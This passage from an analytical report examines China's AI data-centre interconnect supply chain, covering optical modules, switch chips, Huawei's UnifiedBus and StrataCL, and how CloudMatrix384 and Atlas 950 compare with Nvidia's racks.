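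Few of these modules go into Chinese clusters. Foreign customers accounted for over 90% of Innolight's and Eoptolink's sales in 2025, while China bought only about a quarter of the world's transceivers by value. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) attributes this partly to the export controls. Without Nvidia's best chips, Chinese cloud companies build less dense clusters, which need modules of only 100 to 400 gigabits. As with circuit boards, the factories could supply Chinese clusters if foreign orders fell, though some of the capacity is now in Thailand, where both companies have built plants to protect their American sales.

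The American customers would also find it hard to switch suppliers. Analysts cited by Caixin Global thought that makers outside China could fill only 20 to 30% of demand if buyers lost access to Chinese modules. TrendForce estimated that Chinese companies would have about 56% of the world's contract manufacturing capacity for optical modules in 2026. In the summer of 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, was reported to be drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models, and a Reuters story about possible restrictions set off a 13% fall in Innolight's shares. The FCC's final rules left transceivers out, according to *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026). American dependence on Chinese modules gives their makers some protection, because a US ban on selling them chips would also delay American data centres.

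They need that protection because two of the most valuable parts of a fast module come mainly from abroad. One is the laser, which Innolight and Eoptolink buy from Lumentum and Coherent of the United States and Mitsubishi Electric of Japan. The other is the digital signal processor (DSP), a chip that cleans up the signal on its way through the module. Counterpoint Research describes the supply of DSPs as a duopoly of the American companies Broadcom and Marvell.

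Lasers are the more immediate shortage. The scarcest type is the electro-absorption modulated laser (EML), which combines a laser and a very fast shutter on one chip of indium phosphide. The average price of an EML for 100 gigabits a second rose from about 48 yuan in 2023 to 58 yuan in 2025, although prices of such chips normally fall as production grows. Large customers have reportedly reserved much of the capacity (Yole Group's *Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints*). Innolight plans to spend about a quarter of the proceeds of its Hong Kong listing on working capital and on securing materials such as laser chips, according to TrendForce. That is roughly HK$13 billion of the HK$53.4 billion raised.

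Chinese laser makers are catching up first in the simpler lasers used for silicon photonics, which only need to shine steadily because a separate silicon chip switches the light on and off. Chinese companies mass-produce these lasers, and module makers that use them need fewer EMLs. For the 200-gigabit EMLs in the newest modules, Beijing wants domestic companies to supply 45% of demand by 2028. Yuanjie, a laser maker in which Innolight has invested, is among the companies catching up. China also has some leverage over its foreign suppliers because it has required licences for indium phosphide exports since February 2025.

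Chinese companies are much further behind in DSPs, which Caixin Global considers the greater challenge. A DSP for fast modules needs an advanced manufacturing process as well as a good design, so Chinese designers face the same shortage of factories as accelerator makers.

### Modules without a signal processor

Linear pluggable optics (LPO) leave out the DSP. In a link between two switches that uses ordinary modules, the first switch chip sends electrical pulses across a stretch of circuit board, which weakens and blurs them. The DSP in the module recovers the bits from the pulses and makes a clean copy of the signal, which then controls the light. At the other end of the fibre, a second DSP does the same before the signal crosses the last stretch of board.

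A linear module instead uses simple amplifiers, which strengthen the signal but pass on its noise and distortion, so the receiving switch chip has to correct for the whole path at once.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of the cost. Suppose that the two stretches of board and the fibre between them each add the same amount of random noise, and that a receiver at the end of any one of them would misread one bit in a billion. With DSPs, the errors add up to about three in a billion. Without DSPs, the noise builds up over all three sections before any chip decides what the bits are. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of sections, here by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. An error rate of one in a billion means that the noise has to exceed 6 standard deviations to flip a bit. With 1.73 times the noise, the same margin is only

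6 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 3.5 standard deviations,

and normally distributed noise exceeds this about 2.7 times in 10,000. The error-correcting code in common use on fast Ethernet links can cope with about 2.4 wrong bits in 10,000, so this link would just fail.

Designers recover the lost signal margin with shorter wiring, low-loss laminate and better correction circuits in the switch chip. They also use linear modules mainly over distances of up to a few hundred metres, which is enough inside a data hall but not between distant buildings. Operators have to test each combination of switch and module, because a module that works with one switch chip may produce too many errors with another. Linear modules become harder to use as speeds rise, and at 200 gigabits per lane some makers prefer a compromise that keeps the DSP on the sending side only.

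In return, the module uses less power, adds less delay and needs no American DSP. SemiAnalysis has reported that Huawei's CloudMatrix384 uses linear modules. Huawei can do this more easily because it designs the chips at both ends of the link and can tune them to the module. A company that buys its accelerators, switches and modules from different suppliers would find it harder. LPO also depends more on the quality of the switch chip, another area where China is behind.

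### Switch chips

Huawei designs the switch chips for its supernodes itself. The capacity of those in CloudMatrix384 follows from two descriptions of the system. Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *StrataCL*, give each accelerator nearly 400 GB/s of scale-up bandwidth. According to Zuo and colleagues, each of its two dies has seven links, which makes about 28 GB/s per link. The larger switches, in separate racks, use chips with 48 ports:

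48 ports × 28 GB/s ≈ 1,340 GB/s in each direction.

Nvidia's GB200 rack splits the traffic of 72 accelerators, at 900 GB/s each, among 18 switch chips, so each switch chip carries 3,600 GB/s.

| Switch chip | Capacity in each direction (GB/s) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, CloudMatrix384 | about 1,340 | In production systems since 2025 |
| Centec, two fastest models | 1,600 and 3,200 | Small deliveries by 2025 |
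| Nvidia, GB200 NVL72 | 3,600 | In volume |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 5 | 6,400 | In volume since 2023 |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 | 12,800 | Shipping since 2025 |

Huawei's switch chip has about a tenth of the capacity of Broadcom's latest. The comparison is slightly unfair because a scale-up switch and an Ethernet switch do different jobs, but Huawei has to use more chips to move the same data. CloudMatrix384 contains 448 switch chips for its 384 accelerators. Its successor, the Atlas 950, needs faster switching because each Ascend 950 accelerator has 2 terabytes a second of interconnect bandwidth (Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*), probably counting both directions. The same figure for the 910C is just under 0.8 terabytes a second.

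For ordinary data-centre networks, Huawei sells an Ethernet switch with 128 ports of 800 gigabits per second each and its own optical modules. The switch can carry as much traffic as one Tomahawk 6 chip, but Huawei may not have an equivalent chip, because a switch of this size can combine several smaller ones.

Outside Huawei, the best-known Chinese designer of switch chips is Centec of Suzhou, which BIS put on the Entity List in March 2023. Its 2024 revenue was about 1.1 billion yuan, a tiny fraction of Broadcom's. The telecoms company ZTE has also designed a switch chip, Lingyun, for supernodes. Both companies compete with Broadcom, whose chips most Chinese data centres can still buy.

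If TSMC made the switch chips in CloudMatrix384, as Patel and colleagues believe, Huawei has localised their design but not their manufacture. The processes Broadcom has used for its switch chips give an idea of what Chinese factories could make. Broadcom used a 16-nanometre process for its first 1,600 GB/s chip, 7 nanometres for 3,200 GB/s, 5 for 6,400 and 3 for 12,800. SMIC has made 14-nanometre chips since 2019, so it could probably produce a switch chip like the one in CloudMatrix384 without using its scarce 7-nanometre capacity. It would struggle to make anything like a Tomahawk 5 as a single die. Designers could join several smaller dies in one package, but this would use more power and require more work from China's packaging companies.

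### Connectors, copper cable and PCIe chips

Connectors and copper cables can be made without an advanced chip factory, and China has several capable suppliers. Luxshare, better known for assembling Apple products, makes connectors and copper cables that carry 224 gigabits per second per lane, the speed of the newest AI systems. Woer, a Shenzhen company, makes the high-speed copper wire used in other companies' cables, including those of Amphenol, the American market leader. Huafeng, a Sichuan company, is closer to the domestic AI supply chain. It supplies Huawei, whose investment arm owns a small stake in it. By 2025 Huafeng was selling 112-gigabit connectors in volume, and customers were testing its 224-gigabit products.

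The remaining dependence is mostly on imported machines. High-speed copper wire is insulated with a plastic foam whose bubbles have to be very even, and Chinese wire makers have relied on imported extruders to produce it. As with laser drills for substrates, this dependence mainly affects adding production capacity. Amphenol and Molex also have large plants in China.

Chips for PCIe, the standard connection between a server's central processors (CPUs) and its other devices, are harder to replace. A retimer restores a PCIe signal that has travelled too far across a board. Shanghai's Montage Technology is the world's second-largest supplier of retimers, though far behind the American company Astera Labs. Montage has sold retimers for the fifth generation of PCIe since 2023 and sent customers samples for the sixth in January 2025. PCIe switches, which connect many devices to one processor, come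 mainly from Broadcom. Shudu, a Chinese start-up, has designed a fifth-generation switch with 144 lanes. The switch was only starting to reach customers in 2025, when a Beijing property developer agreed to buy control of the company.

Retimers are small chips, far below the foundry rule's transistor limit, so foreign factories have been able to make them for unlisted Chinese designers. The November 2026 changes to the rule may delay even these chips.

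Huawei has reduced its need for PCIe chips by using its own protocol, UnifiedBus, to connect processors. In a CloudMatrix384 node, four CPUs and eight accelerators connect to the same seven switch chips through UnifiedBus.

### How one accelerator reads another's memory

UnifiedBus treats the memory of every accelerator in a supernode as part of one large address map. Before an accelerator can read from another's memory, the two have to prepare it. Hu and colleagues describe four steps:

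1. The accelerator that owns the memory issues a handle, a kind of reference to a particular block.
2. The accelerator that wants to read the block imports the handle.
3. It reserves a range of its own addresses for the block.
4. It records in its page table, the list that links addresses to physical memory, that this range belongs to the other accelerator's high-bandwidth memory.

After that, a core reads another chip's memory with the same load instruction that it uses for its own. When the hardware looks up the address and it is on another chip, the UnifiedBus controller sends a request through the switches. The controller at the other end fetches the data and returns it without needing any program on the second accelerator.

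An ordinary scale-out network also lets machines read one another's memory, through remote direct memory access (RDMA), but this takes more steps because the network card is a separate device behind the PCIe connection. The processor writes an order into memory and alerts the card. The card fetches the order, sends the request, and later writes a note that the data has arrived, which the processor then has to find. Li (2026), in *OpenURMA*, calculates that a small read crosses the PCIe connection four times, which takes about 1.5 of its 2 microseconds. UnifiedBus avoids these crossings because its controller is on the chip itself.

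The controller fits there partly because it has less to remember. An RDMA card normally stores a separate record, of about 512 bytes, for each pair of local program and remote destination. With 1,024 of each, that makes

1,024 × 1,024 × 512 bytes ≈ 537 megabytes,

too much for the card's own memory. UnifiedBus keeps one record per local program and another per remote machine, so it adds the two numbers instead of multiplying them. In Li's example, its tables take about 110 kilobytes. Programs can also choose how strictly messages have to arrive in order. When accelerators add up their corrections to a model, for instance, the order makes no difference to the method, and waiting for a late message would only waste time.

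Li built an open version of the UnifiedBus protocol from Huawei's specification and simulated a 64-byte read between two machines. The read took about 500 nanoseconds, compared with 2,186 for RDMA in the same simulator. Li worked on the early design of UnifiedBus, so the test is not independent. It also does not measure Huawei's own chips.

Hu and colleagues did measure a real CloudMatrix384:

| Where the data is | Delay (microseconds) | Bandwidth in one direction (GB/s) |
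|---|---|---|
| Other die in the same accelerator | 0.2 | 210 |
| Another accelerator in the same node | 0.7 | 170 |
| An accelerator in another node | 2.1 | 150 |

Communication between nodes therefore has 12% less bandwidth and 1.4 microseconds more delay than communication within a node. In Huawei's own description of the system, Zuo and colleagues report a bandwidth loss of under 3% and less than 1 microsecond of extra delay. They may have measured differently, but the higher figures come from a later paper that also has Huawei co-authors, who had no obvious reason to make the network look worse. Programmers can address the supernode's memory as if it belonged to one machine, but each die reads its own memory at 1,600 GB/s, about ten times as fast as it can read another node's.

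### What Huawei published

Huawei released the UnifiedBus 2.0 specification in September 2025. It is more than 500 pages long, according to *A Story of Unified Bus* (2025), an essay by one of the protocol's early designers, and it covers everything from the physical link to the commands that programs use. Huawei says version 2.0 can join more than 10,000 accelerators in one supernode. It has also open-sourced much of the software, including *UMDK*, its communication library for UnifiedBus, and a system that lets machines share physical memory (*Kunpeng UB Transport for Mooncake*).

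Huawei has not published the design of its chips. Another company can read how a UnifiedBus controller should behave, but has to design the controller itself and find a factory to make it. It would also need switches. Huawei is the obvious supplier of those, but would also be a competitor if the company sells accelerators.

Huawei argues that a single protocol lets any port connect to any kind of device without translation, which saves time and lets designers use every fast link on a chip for any purpose (Liao 2025, *UB-mesh*). CloudMatrix384 uses UnifiedBus only inside the supernode. Between supernodes it uses RDMA over Ethernet, because existing software is built for it.

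Some of Huawei's claims for the new version are also hard to judge. Converge Digest's *Huawei Unveils Next-Gen Ascend Chips, SuperPoDs, and UnifiedBus Interconnect* reports that the new version cuts the delay between cabinets to 2.1 microseconds, but Hu and colleagues measured the same delay between nodes on the older system, so the two figures probably refer to different things. The Atlas 950, with up to 8,192 accelerators, was due to go on sale in the last quarter of 2026. Independent measurements of it would be more informative than the specification.

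### StrataCL and the cost of immature software

Software determines how much of a link's speed a model can use. Programs on Huawei's accelerators normally exchange data through the HCCL library, the counterpart of Nvidia's NCCL. HCCL copies outgoing data from the program's memory into its own buffer, sends it, and copies it out of another buffer at the receiving end. The extra copies matter little on a slow network, but on UnifiedBus they take up a noticeable part of the transfer time and use memory bandwidth that calculations need. In one training run, calculations that overlapped with HCCL's transfers ran 25% slower, compared with 13% slower using a version of HCCL that skips the copies.

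Researchers from Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei developed StrataCL, which also removes the copies. The accelerators then read one another's program memory directly, so they have to complete the four preparatory steps for every block. Doing this just before each exchange takes longer with more accelerators. Reserving a large shared area in advance avoids the delay but wastes memory. StrataCL instead starts the preparation in the background as soon as a program allocates memory. In the workloads the researchers traced, at least 2.6 seconds passed before the program first used the memory for an exchange, while the preparation took milliseconds at most. StrataCL also gives each block the same address on every accelerator, which avoids address lookups later.

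It makes three further changes to the exchanges themselves:

- For small and medium amounts of data, every accelerator reads from all the others at once. HCCL's usual method passes data round a ring, and each step has to wait for the last. Reading directly was up to 4.5 times as fast, for messages of 64 kilobytes, but the ring was better above 16 megabytes because the direct reads got in one another's way.
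- StrataCL divides the transfers among a chip's cores according to how much data each has to move and how far away it is. This cut the gap between the first and last core to finish from about 43% to within 5%.
- A separate copying engine can move the data. Otherwise, filling the links takes 24 of the 48 cores that each die has for such work. The engine is about 9% slower, but frees the cores for calculation more than 95% of the time.

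Hu and colleagues tested the library on a CloudMatrix384 with up to 512 dies, or 256 accelerators. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a mixture-of-experts model, served 1.9 times as many requests on 192 dies with the library as with HCCL. They added the techniques one at a time to find the source of the gain. Removing the copies but preparing memory at the last moment gave 1.1 times HCCL's throughput. Preparing memory in the background raised this to 1.4 times, dividing the work better raised it to 1.7, and adding the copying engine raised it to 1.9. Training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2 on 512 dies was up to 1.4 times as fast.

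These gains reflect the shortcomings of HCCL, Huawei's standard library, as much as the strengths of StrataCL, since HCCL had evidently left close to half of the system's possible throughput unused on this workload. The paper also reports that StrataCL moved data between experts at 130 GB/s, compared with 61 GB/s for DeepSeek's own library on Nvidia hardware. But the Nvidia machines used InfiniBand, a scale-out network, so the result does not show that UnifiedBus beats NVLink. A prototype on eight Nvidia B200s connected by NVLink achieved 1.3 times the throughput of Nvidia's standard library, which suggests that Nvidia's software also has room for improvement, though apparently less than Huawei's.

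### Rival protocols

UnifiedBus is one of many Chinese attempts at an answer to NVLink. The main alternatives come from cloud companies, a telecom operator and other chip designers:

- Alibaba started ALink System in 2024. It builds on UALink, an open standard that AMD and other American companies lead, and Alibaba joined UALink's board in January 2025.
- Tencent and a government research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, lead ETH-X, which uses Ethernet for scale-up links.
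- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has its own Ethernet-based protocol, EthLink.
- China Mobile promotes OISA. Its second version, from 2025, allows up to 1,024 accelerators in a group.
- The processor designer Hygon opened its protocol, HSL, to other companies in September 2025. Its affiliate Sugon sells a supernode of 640 accelerators and a scale-out network called scaleFabric, which resembles InfiniBand and uses Sugon's own switch chip.

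Several makers of accelerators also have private links, such as Moore Threads' MTLink and MetaX's MetaXLink.

So many protocols could leave each switch-chip designer with too few customers. Suppose that designing a switch chip costs 500 million yuan, and that supernodes need about 1.17 switch chips per accelerator, as CloudMatrix384 does. A company that sells 50,000 accelerators a year would need some 58,000 switch chips, and the design would add about 8,600 yuan to the cost of each. If Huawei put all of the 750,000 accelerators it reportedly plans for 2026 into such systems, it would need 875,000 switch chips, and the design would add less than 600 yuan to each. Smaller supernodes need fewer switches, and the design cost is an assumption, but changing that cost would not alter the roughly 15-fold difference per chip. Huawei, like Nvidia, is large enough to support its own protocol, but its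 smaller competitors probably are not.

The split among protocols is less damaging than their number suggests, because some hardware can be shared. ETH-X and EthLink both run over Ethernet, so one switch chip could serve both with modest changes. Transceivers, connectors and cables carry the same kinds of signal under any protocol, so their makers can sell to everyone. Duplication is worst in switch chips built for a single protocol and in software. StrataCL, written for one company's supernode, took about 26,000 lines of code and still relies on Huawei's underlying software.

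Beijing could impose a common standard, but the companies have reasons to resist. Cloud companies want a protocol that lets them mix accelerators from different suppliers, including American ones when they can get them. Huawei gains more if they adopt its own protocol, UnifiedBus. Ethernet seems the most likely common standard for companies other than Huawei, because Chinese companies already make Ethernet switch chips and can use Broadcom's until their own are good enough. This would keep the smaller accelerator makers dependent on an American supplier for longer than Huawei.

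| Layer | Chinese capability in 2026 | Remaining foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Optical transceivers | Seven of the ten largest makers; most high-speed sales abroad | Lasers and signal processors |
| Lasers | Steady lasers for silicon photonics in volume; target of 45% of 200-gigabit EMLs by 2028 | Most of the fastest EMLs, from the United States and Japan |
| Signal processors | Far behind; linear modules avoid them over short distances | Broadcom and Marvell |
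| Scale-up switch chips | Huawei's own, in production systems | Manufacture, if TSMC made those in CloudMatrix384 |
| Ethernet switch chips | Centec's, up to 3,200 GB/s, in small deliveries by 2025 | Broadcom and Nvidia for the fastest; advanced factories |
| Connectors and copper cable | Luxshare, Huafeng and Woer; 112 gigabits per lane in volume, and 224 from the leaders | Some machines for making wire |
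| Retimers | Montage, second in the world | Astera Labs for most of the market |
| PCIe switches | Shudu's first products reaching customers in 2025; less needed in Huawei's supernodes | Broadcom |
| Protocols | UnifiedBus, with a published specification; at least five rivals | Alibaba's builds on the American-led UALink |

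## Whether larger clusters can make up for weaker chips

Huawei developed UnifiedBus because it could not make chips as fast as Nvidia's. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that the company's single chips were a generation behind American ones and that it used "cluster computing to compensate for single chips". Schneider (2025), who translated the interview in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, warned that Huawei has reasons to sound modest, because Washington may be more willing to relax its controls if Chinese chips look weak. But Ren also said that, with stacking and clustering, Huawei's computing results matched the state of the art.

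Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, made the case at more length that September. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) expects mainland China to lag in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time", so Huawei has to build with the processes it can get. Huawei also has three decades of experience in connecting telecoms equipment. Xu concludes that it should connect many more chips than its rivals do. Huawei began work on UnifiedBus in 2019, the year BIS put it on the Entity List.

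### CloudMatrix384 and Nvidia's rack of 2025

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 was the first large test of whether larger clusters can make up for weaker chips. Huawei launched the hardware in March 2025 as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, and CloudMatrix384 is the version its cloud business rents out. The system has 384 Ascend 910C accelerators, with eight in each of its 48 servers. The servers fill 12 racks, and four more racks hold switches.

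Data between servers crosses two tiers of switches. Each server has 16 accelerator dies and seven switch chips on its board, and every die has one link to each chip. Each switch chip therefore has 16 links from the dies, and it has another 16 to different chips in the switch racks, so it can pass on everything the accelerators send at full speed. A chip in the switch racks has 48 ports, one for each server, so Huawei can't add a 49th server to this layout without adding a third tier or making a larger switch chip.

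Nvidia's competing product at the time was the GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, put Huawei's system at 300 petaflops (PFLOPS) in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's rack reaches 180. Per accelerator, that is

300 ÷ 384 ≈ 0.78 PFLOPS for the Ascend, and 180 ÷ 72 = 2.5 for the Blackwell.

An Ascend 910C is therefore just under a third as fast as a Blackwell. Huawei uses 5.3 times as many chips, which makes its system about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's. Huawei's system also has 3.6 times as much HBM and 2.1 times the total memory bandwidth, but it needs far more electricity.

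Comparing a single CloudMatrix384 with a single Nvidia rack favors Huawei, because a buyer could put two Nvidia racks side by side and reach 360 PFLOPS with 144 accelerators. However, the two racks would not share a scale-up network like the one that lets all 384 accelerators in CloudMatrix384 exchange data quickly. In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system, with 256 H100s connected by two tiers of switches and optical links, but then dropped it as too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable, according to Patel and colleagues.

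By September 2025, Huawei had installed more than 300 of these supernodes for over 20 customers, according to Eric Xu. A year later, Huawei put the number at more than 1,000 (TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). If full, 1,000 supernodes would hold 384,000 accelerators.

### The 6,912 optical modules

CloudMatrix384 extends over 16 racks, too far for the copper cables that Nvidia uses, so its two tiers of switches need optical links. The 48 servers each have seven switch chips with 16 outgoing links:

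48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 links, or 14 per accelerator.

Each link carries about 28 GB/s, or 224 gigabits a second, so a 400-gigabit module can handle roughly two. But every link needs a module at both ends, which brings the total back to 14 modules per accelerator. The scale-out network adds four more:

384 × (14 + 4) = 6,912 modules.

Patel and colleagues give this total and describe the modules as 400-gigabit. Some press accounts say 800-gigabit, but the lower figure fits the measured bandwidth better, because about half as many 800-gigabit modules could carry the same traffic.

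Using so many modules puts reliability at risk. If one in a hundred failed each year, the supernode would lose more than one a week. Optical cables can fail up to a hundred times as often as short copper ones. Eric Xu says Huawei has since made its optical links a hundred times more reliable and extended their reach beyond 200 metres. The new links detect a fault and switch to another path within about 100 nanoseconds, so programs should not be affected. If both hundredfold figures are right, Huawei's optical links are now about as reliable as short copper ones, but Xu gave no failure counts from working systems.

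### Serving DeepSeek's models

A supernode can have a higher theoretical speed than Nvidia's rack and still do less useful work. The best evidence on CloudMatrix384 comes from two papers on serving (running a finished model for users), both with tests run by Huawei's engineers.

Serving a model has two phases. In prefill, the system processes the user's whole prompt at once, which mainly takes arithmetic. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. Memory bandwidth matters more in decode because the system has to read the model's parameters and the stored results for the conversation from memory at every step.

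Zuo and colleagues, from Huawei and the Chinese AI cloud company SiliconFlow, tested DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. They put one expert on each of 320 dies. DeepSeek's own service used groups of 144 Nvidia H800s for decode, with three experts on each chip. Putting only one expert on each die makes answers faster because no die has to run several in turn, but it requires a network that can connect hundreds of dies without long delays.

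The second paper, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Huawei's xDeepServe team, 2025), describes the software behind Huawei's commercial service. Its main examples are also DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. In one arrangement, the team ran the experts on 288 of the 768 dies and attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, on the other 480.

| Test | Time per token | Tokens a second per accelerator | Source |
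|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, prefill, prompts of about 4,000 tokens | Does not apply | 6,688 | Zuo and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, decode | Under 50 milliseconds | 1,943 | Zuo and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, decode | Under 15 milliseconds | 538 | Zuo and colleagues |
| Huawei's commercial software, decode, peak | About 50 milliseconds | 2,400 | xDeepServe team |

At 50 milliseconds per token, each user gets 20 tokens a second, and one accelerator can serve about 97 users at once. At 15 milliseconds, each user gets 67 tokens a second, but the accelerator can serve only about eight users. The peak of 2,400 also comes from a slower setting than the 35 milliseconds Huawei's service aims for in most cases.

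DeepSeek's H800s averaged 1,850 tokens a second each in decode, so the Ascend 910C did slightly better. Zuo and colleagues emphasise tokens per unit of theoretical arithmetic speed, and the Ascend is clearly ahead on that measure, which favours a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory. The 910C reads its memory at about 3,200 GB/s and the H800 at 3,350, which probably explains why their decode results are so close. The tests also differ, because Zuo and colleagues used prompts of a fixed length, while DeepSeek's average comes from a live service with all kinds of requests.

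These results support Huawei's case, because the 910C could match an H800 on a large and demanding model. But the H800 was a cut-down chip, and Nvidia was selling Blackwell outside China by the time of these tests.

### Atlas 950, announced and delivered

Huawei planned a much bigger system next, the Atlas 950, which Eric Xu announced in September 2025. It would have up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT accelerators in 160 cabinets, cover about 1,000 square metres and reach 8,000 PFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic. Xu expected it to have 6.7 times the computing power of the system Nvidia planned for late 2026 and to remain the world's most powerful supernode for years.

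Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications*, as they appeared on its website in July 2026, describe a smaller machine with a choice of 64 or 1,024 accelerators.

| Atlas 950 | Announced in September 2025 | Listed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest size | 8,192 accelerators | 1,024 accelerators |
| 8-bit arithmetic per accelerator | 1 PFLOPS | 0.92 PFLOPS |
| Memory per accelerator | 144 GB | 96 GB |
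| Memory bandwidth per accelerator | 4 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Link bandwidth per accelerator, both directions | 2 TB/s | 1.68 TB/s |
| Total memory at the largest size | 1,152 TB | about 98 TB |

Huawei has not explained the difference. A memory shortage would account for the smaller stacks, and other reports of a shortage make this plausible. Huawei may also be selling the smaller version first. A Huawei press release from early 2026, which AAP published as *Huawei's SuperPoD Portfolio Creates New Option for Global Computing* (2026), still advertised 8,192 accelerators. CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) gave the same number in September, along with 144 GB of memory.

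Customers were using Ascend 950 systems by December 2026, but the size of those systems is unclear. Huawei said in September that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that the company began renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the first cluster built on the 950DT started work only in mid-November, in a southern coastal city. The earlier systems may therefore have used the 950PR, a sister chip with cheaper memory that Huawei designed for prefill and recommender systems. None of these reports describes a supernode of 8,192 accelerators in operation.

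Huawei has also scaled back its plans for the following generation. In 2025 Eric Xu promised an Atlas 960 with 15,488 accelerators and 30,000 PFLOPS for the end of 2027. The Ascend 960 supernode that Huawei presented in September 2026 has 4,096 accelerators and 8,000 PFLOPS, but Huawei moved the first Ascend 960 chip forward to the first quarter of 2027. The new system also uses near-packaged optics, which convert signals to light beside the chip instead of in a plug-in module. According to TechNode, Huawei claims that 5,500 near-packaged units replace 40,000 plug-in modules of 800 gigabits each. That would be about ten modules per accelerator, so Huawei had good reason to look for an alternative.

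### Nvidia's rack of 2026

Nvidia's 2026 system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, again has 72 accelerators in one rack. Nvidia originally called it NVL144 because each accelerator contains two large dies, which is how Eric Xu came to compare it with 144 processors. Xu's ratio of 6.7 puts the rack at about

8,000 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 1,200 PFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic.

The largest Atlas 950 listed on Huawei's product page has about 940 PFLOPS, less than a single Nvidia rack, even though it has 14 times as many accelerators.

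| System | Accelerators | 8-bit arithmetic (PFLOPS) | HBM (TB) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix384, 2025 | 384 | about 580 | 49 | about 1,200 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72, 2025 | 72 | 360 | about 14 | about 580 |
| Atlas 950, announced | 8,192 | 8,000 | 1,152 | about 33,000 |
| Atlas 950, largest listed | 1,024 | about 940 | 98 | about 4,100 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72, 2026 | 72 | about 1,200 | about 21 | about 1,600 |

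The reason is that Nvidia's chips improved much faster. In 2025 one Blackwell did as much 8-bit arithmetic as 3.3 Ascend 910Cs, while one Rubin does as much as 18 Ascend 950DTs. The 950DT is slower than the 910C, with 0.92 PFLOPS against 1.5 in 8-bit arithmetic and 0.49 against 0.78 in 16-bit. The 8-bit comparison is loose, because the 910C uses integers and the 950DT can also use floating-point numbers. Huawei mainly improved the links, which are more than twice as fast, and the memory bandwidth, which rose by a quarter. The 950DT can also do 4-bit arithmetic at nearly twice its 8-bit speed.

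Eric Xu's performance targets for the full-size Atlas 950 are consistent with this. Xu promised that it would train models 17 times as fast as the older supernode, using 21 times as many accelerators. Each new accelerator would therefore train models about a fifth more slowly than an old one.

Huawei's 1,024-accelerator Atlas 950 still has an advantage in memory, with 2.6 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's rack and almost five times the capacity. A single Rubin reads its memory 5.5 times as fast as a 950DT, a much smaller gap than the 18-fold one in arithmetic, and its links are only about twice as fast. The number of Ascends needed to replace one Rubin therefore depends heavily on the workload. Decode, which is limited mostly by memory bandwidth, might take five or six. Prefill and training, which are limited mostly by arithmetic, could take 18, or fewer if the Rubins are idle more of the time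 than the Ascends.

### Why doubling the chips does not double the speed

These ratios hold only if accelerators stay as busy in a larger cluster as in a smaller one, but those in a larger cluster have to exchange more data and wait for one another more often.

The xDeepServe team found that communication in Huawei's own service, which means sending tokens to the experts and collecting the results, took at least 25% of the time spent on the model's expert layers. Suppose a layer takes 100 microseconds, 25 for communication and 75 for arithmetic. Doubling the number of accelerators cuts the arithmetic to 37.5 microseconds. If communication still takes 25, the layer takes 62.5 microseconds and runs 1.6 times as fast. With four times as many accelerators it runs 2.3 times as fast, and no number of accelerators could make it more than four times as fast.

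This limit applies when an operator wants to finish the same work sooner. If a cloud company instead uses the extra accelerators to serve more people, with each group handling its own users, output rises almost in proportion to the number of groups. Better software can also reduce communication time, as StrataCL did by removing unnecessary copies.

Waiting is harder to avoid, because every accelerator in a synchronised job has to finish a step before any of them can go on. If each one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being late, at least one is late in 0.7% of steps with 72 accelerators, 10% with 1,024 and 56% with 8,192. Even at 768 dies, xDeepServe had to limit these delays by balancing the load between experts and scheduling the software's memory clean-up so that it would not interrupt the work at random moments.

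Larger clusters also break down more often. If each of the 419 interruptions to Meta's training of Llama 3 405B had stopped work for ten minutes, Meta would have lost about 70 hours, or 5% of the 54 days. With twice as many chips, each half as fast and with the same failure rate, the loss would be nearly 11%. According to TechNode, Huawei's design goals for its Ascend 950 cloud service are to restart within ten minutes of a failure and to keep a training job going for 40 days. Huawei has not published a record of failures from a long run.

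Supernodes reduce some of these losses compared with ordinary clusters. A Lenovo manager told China Daily, in *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), that the company's supernodes were over 30% more efficient than traditional servers. Even if this seller's estimate is right, such a gain makes up for only a small part of an 18-fold difference between chips.

### Training across many supernodes

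Training a large model takes more than one supernode. Training Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days would take an estimated 18,500 H100s, which have a combined speed of about 18,300 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. The same speed would take

18,300 ÷ 300 = 61 CloudMatrix384 systems, with about 23,400 accelerators,

if the Ascends were equally busy. UnifiedBus has several times the bandwidth of the network between these systems, so the 61 supernodes would have to exchange their corrections over slower links. A large supernode can keep more of the heaviest exchanges on fast links, but it does not remove the need for the slower network.

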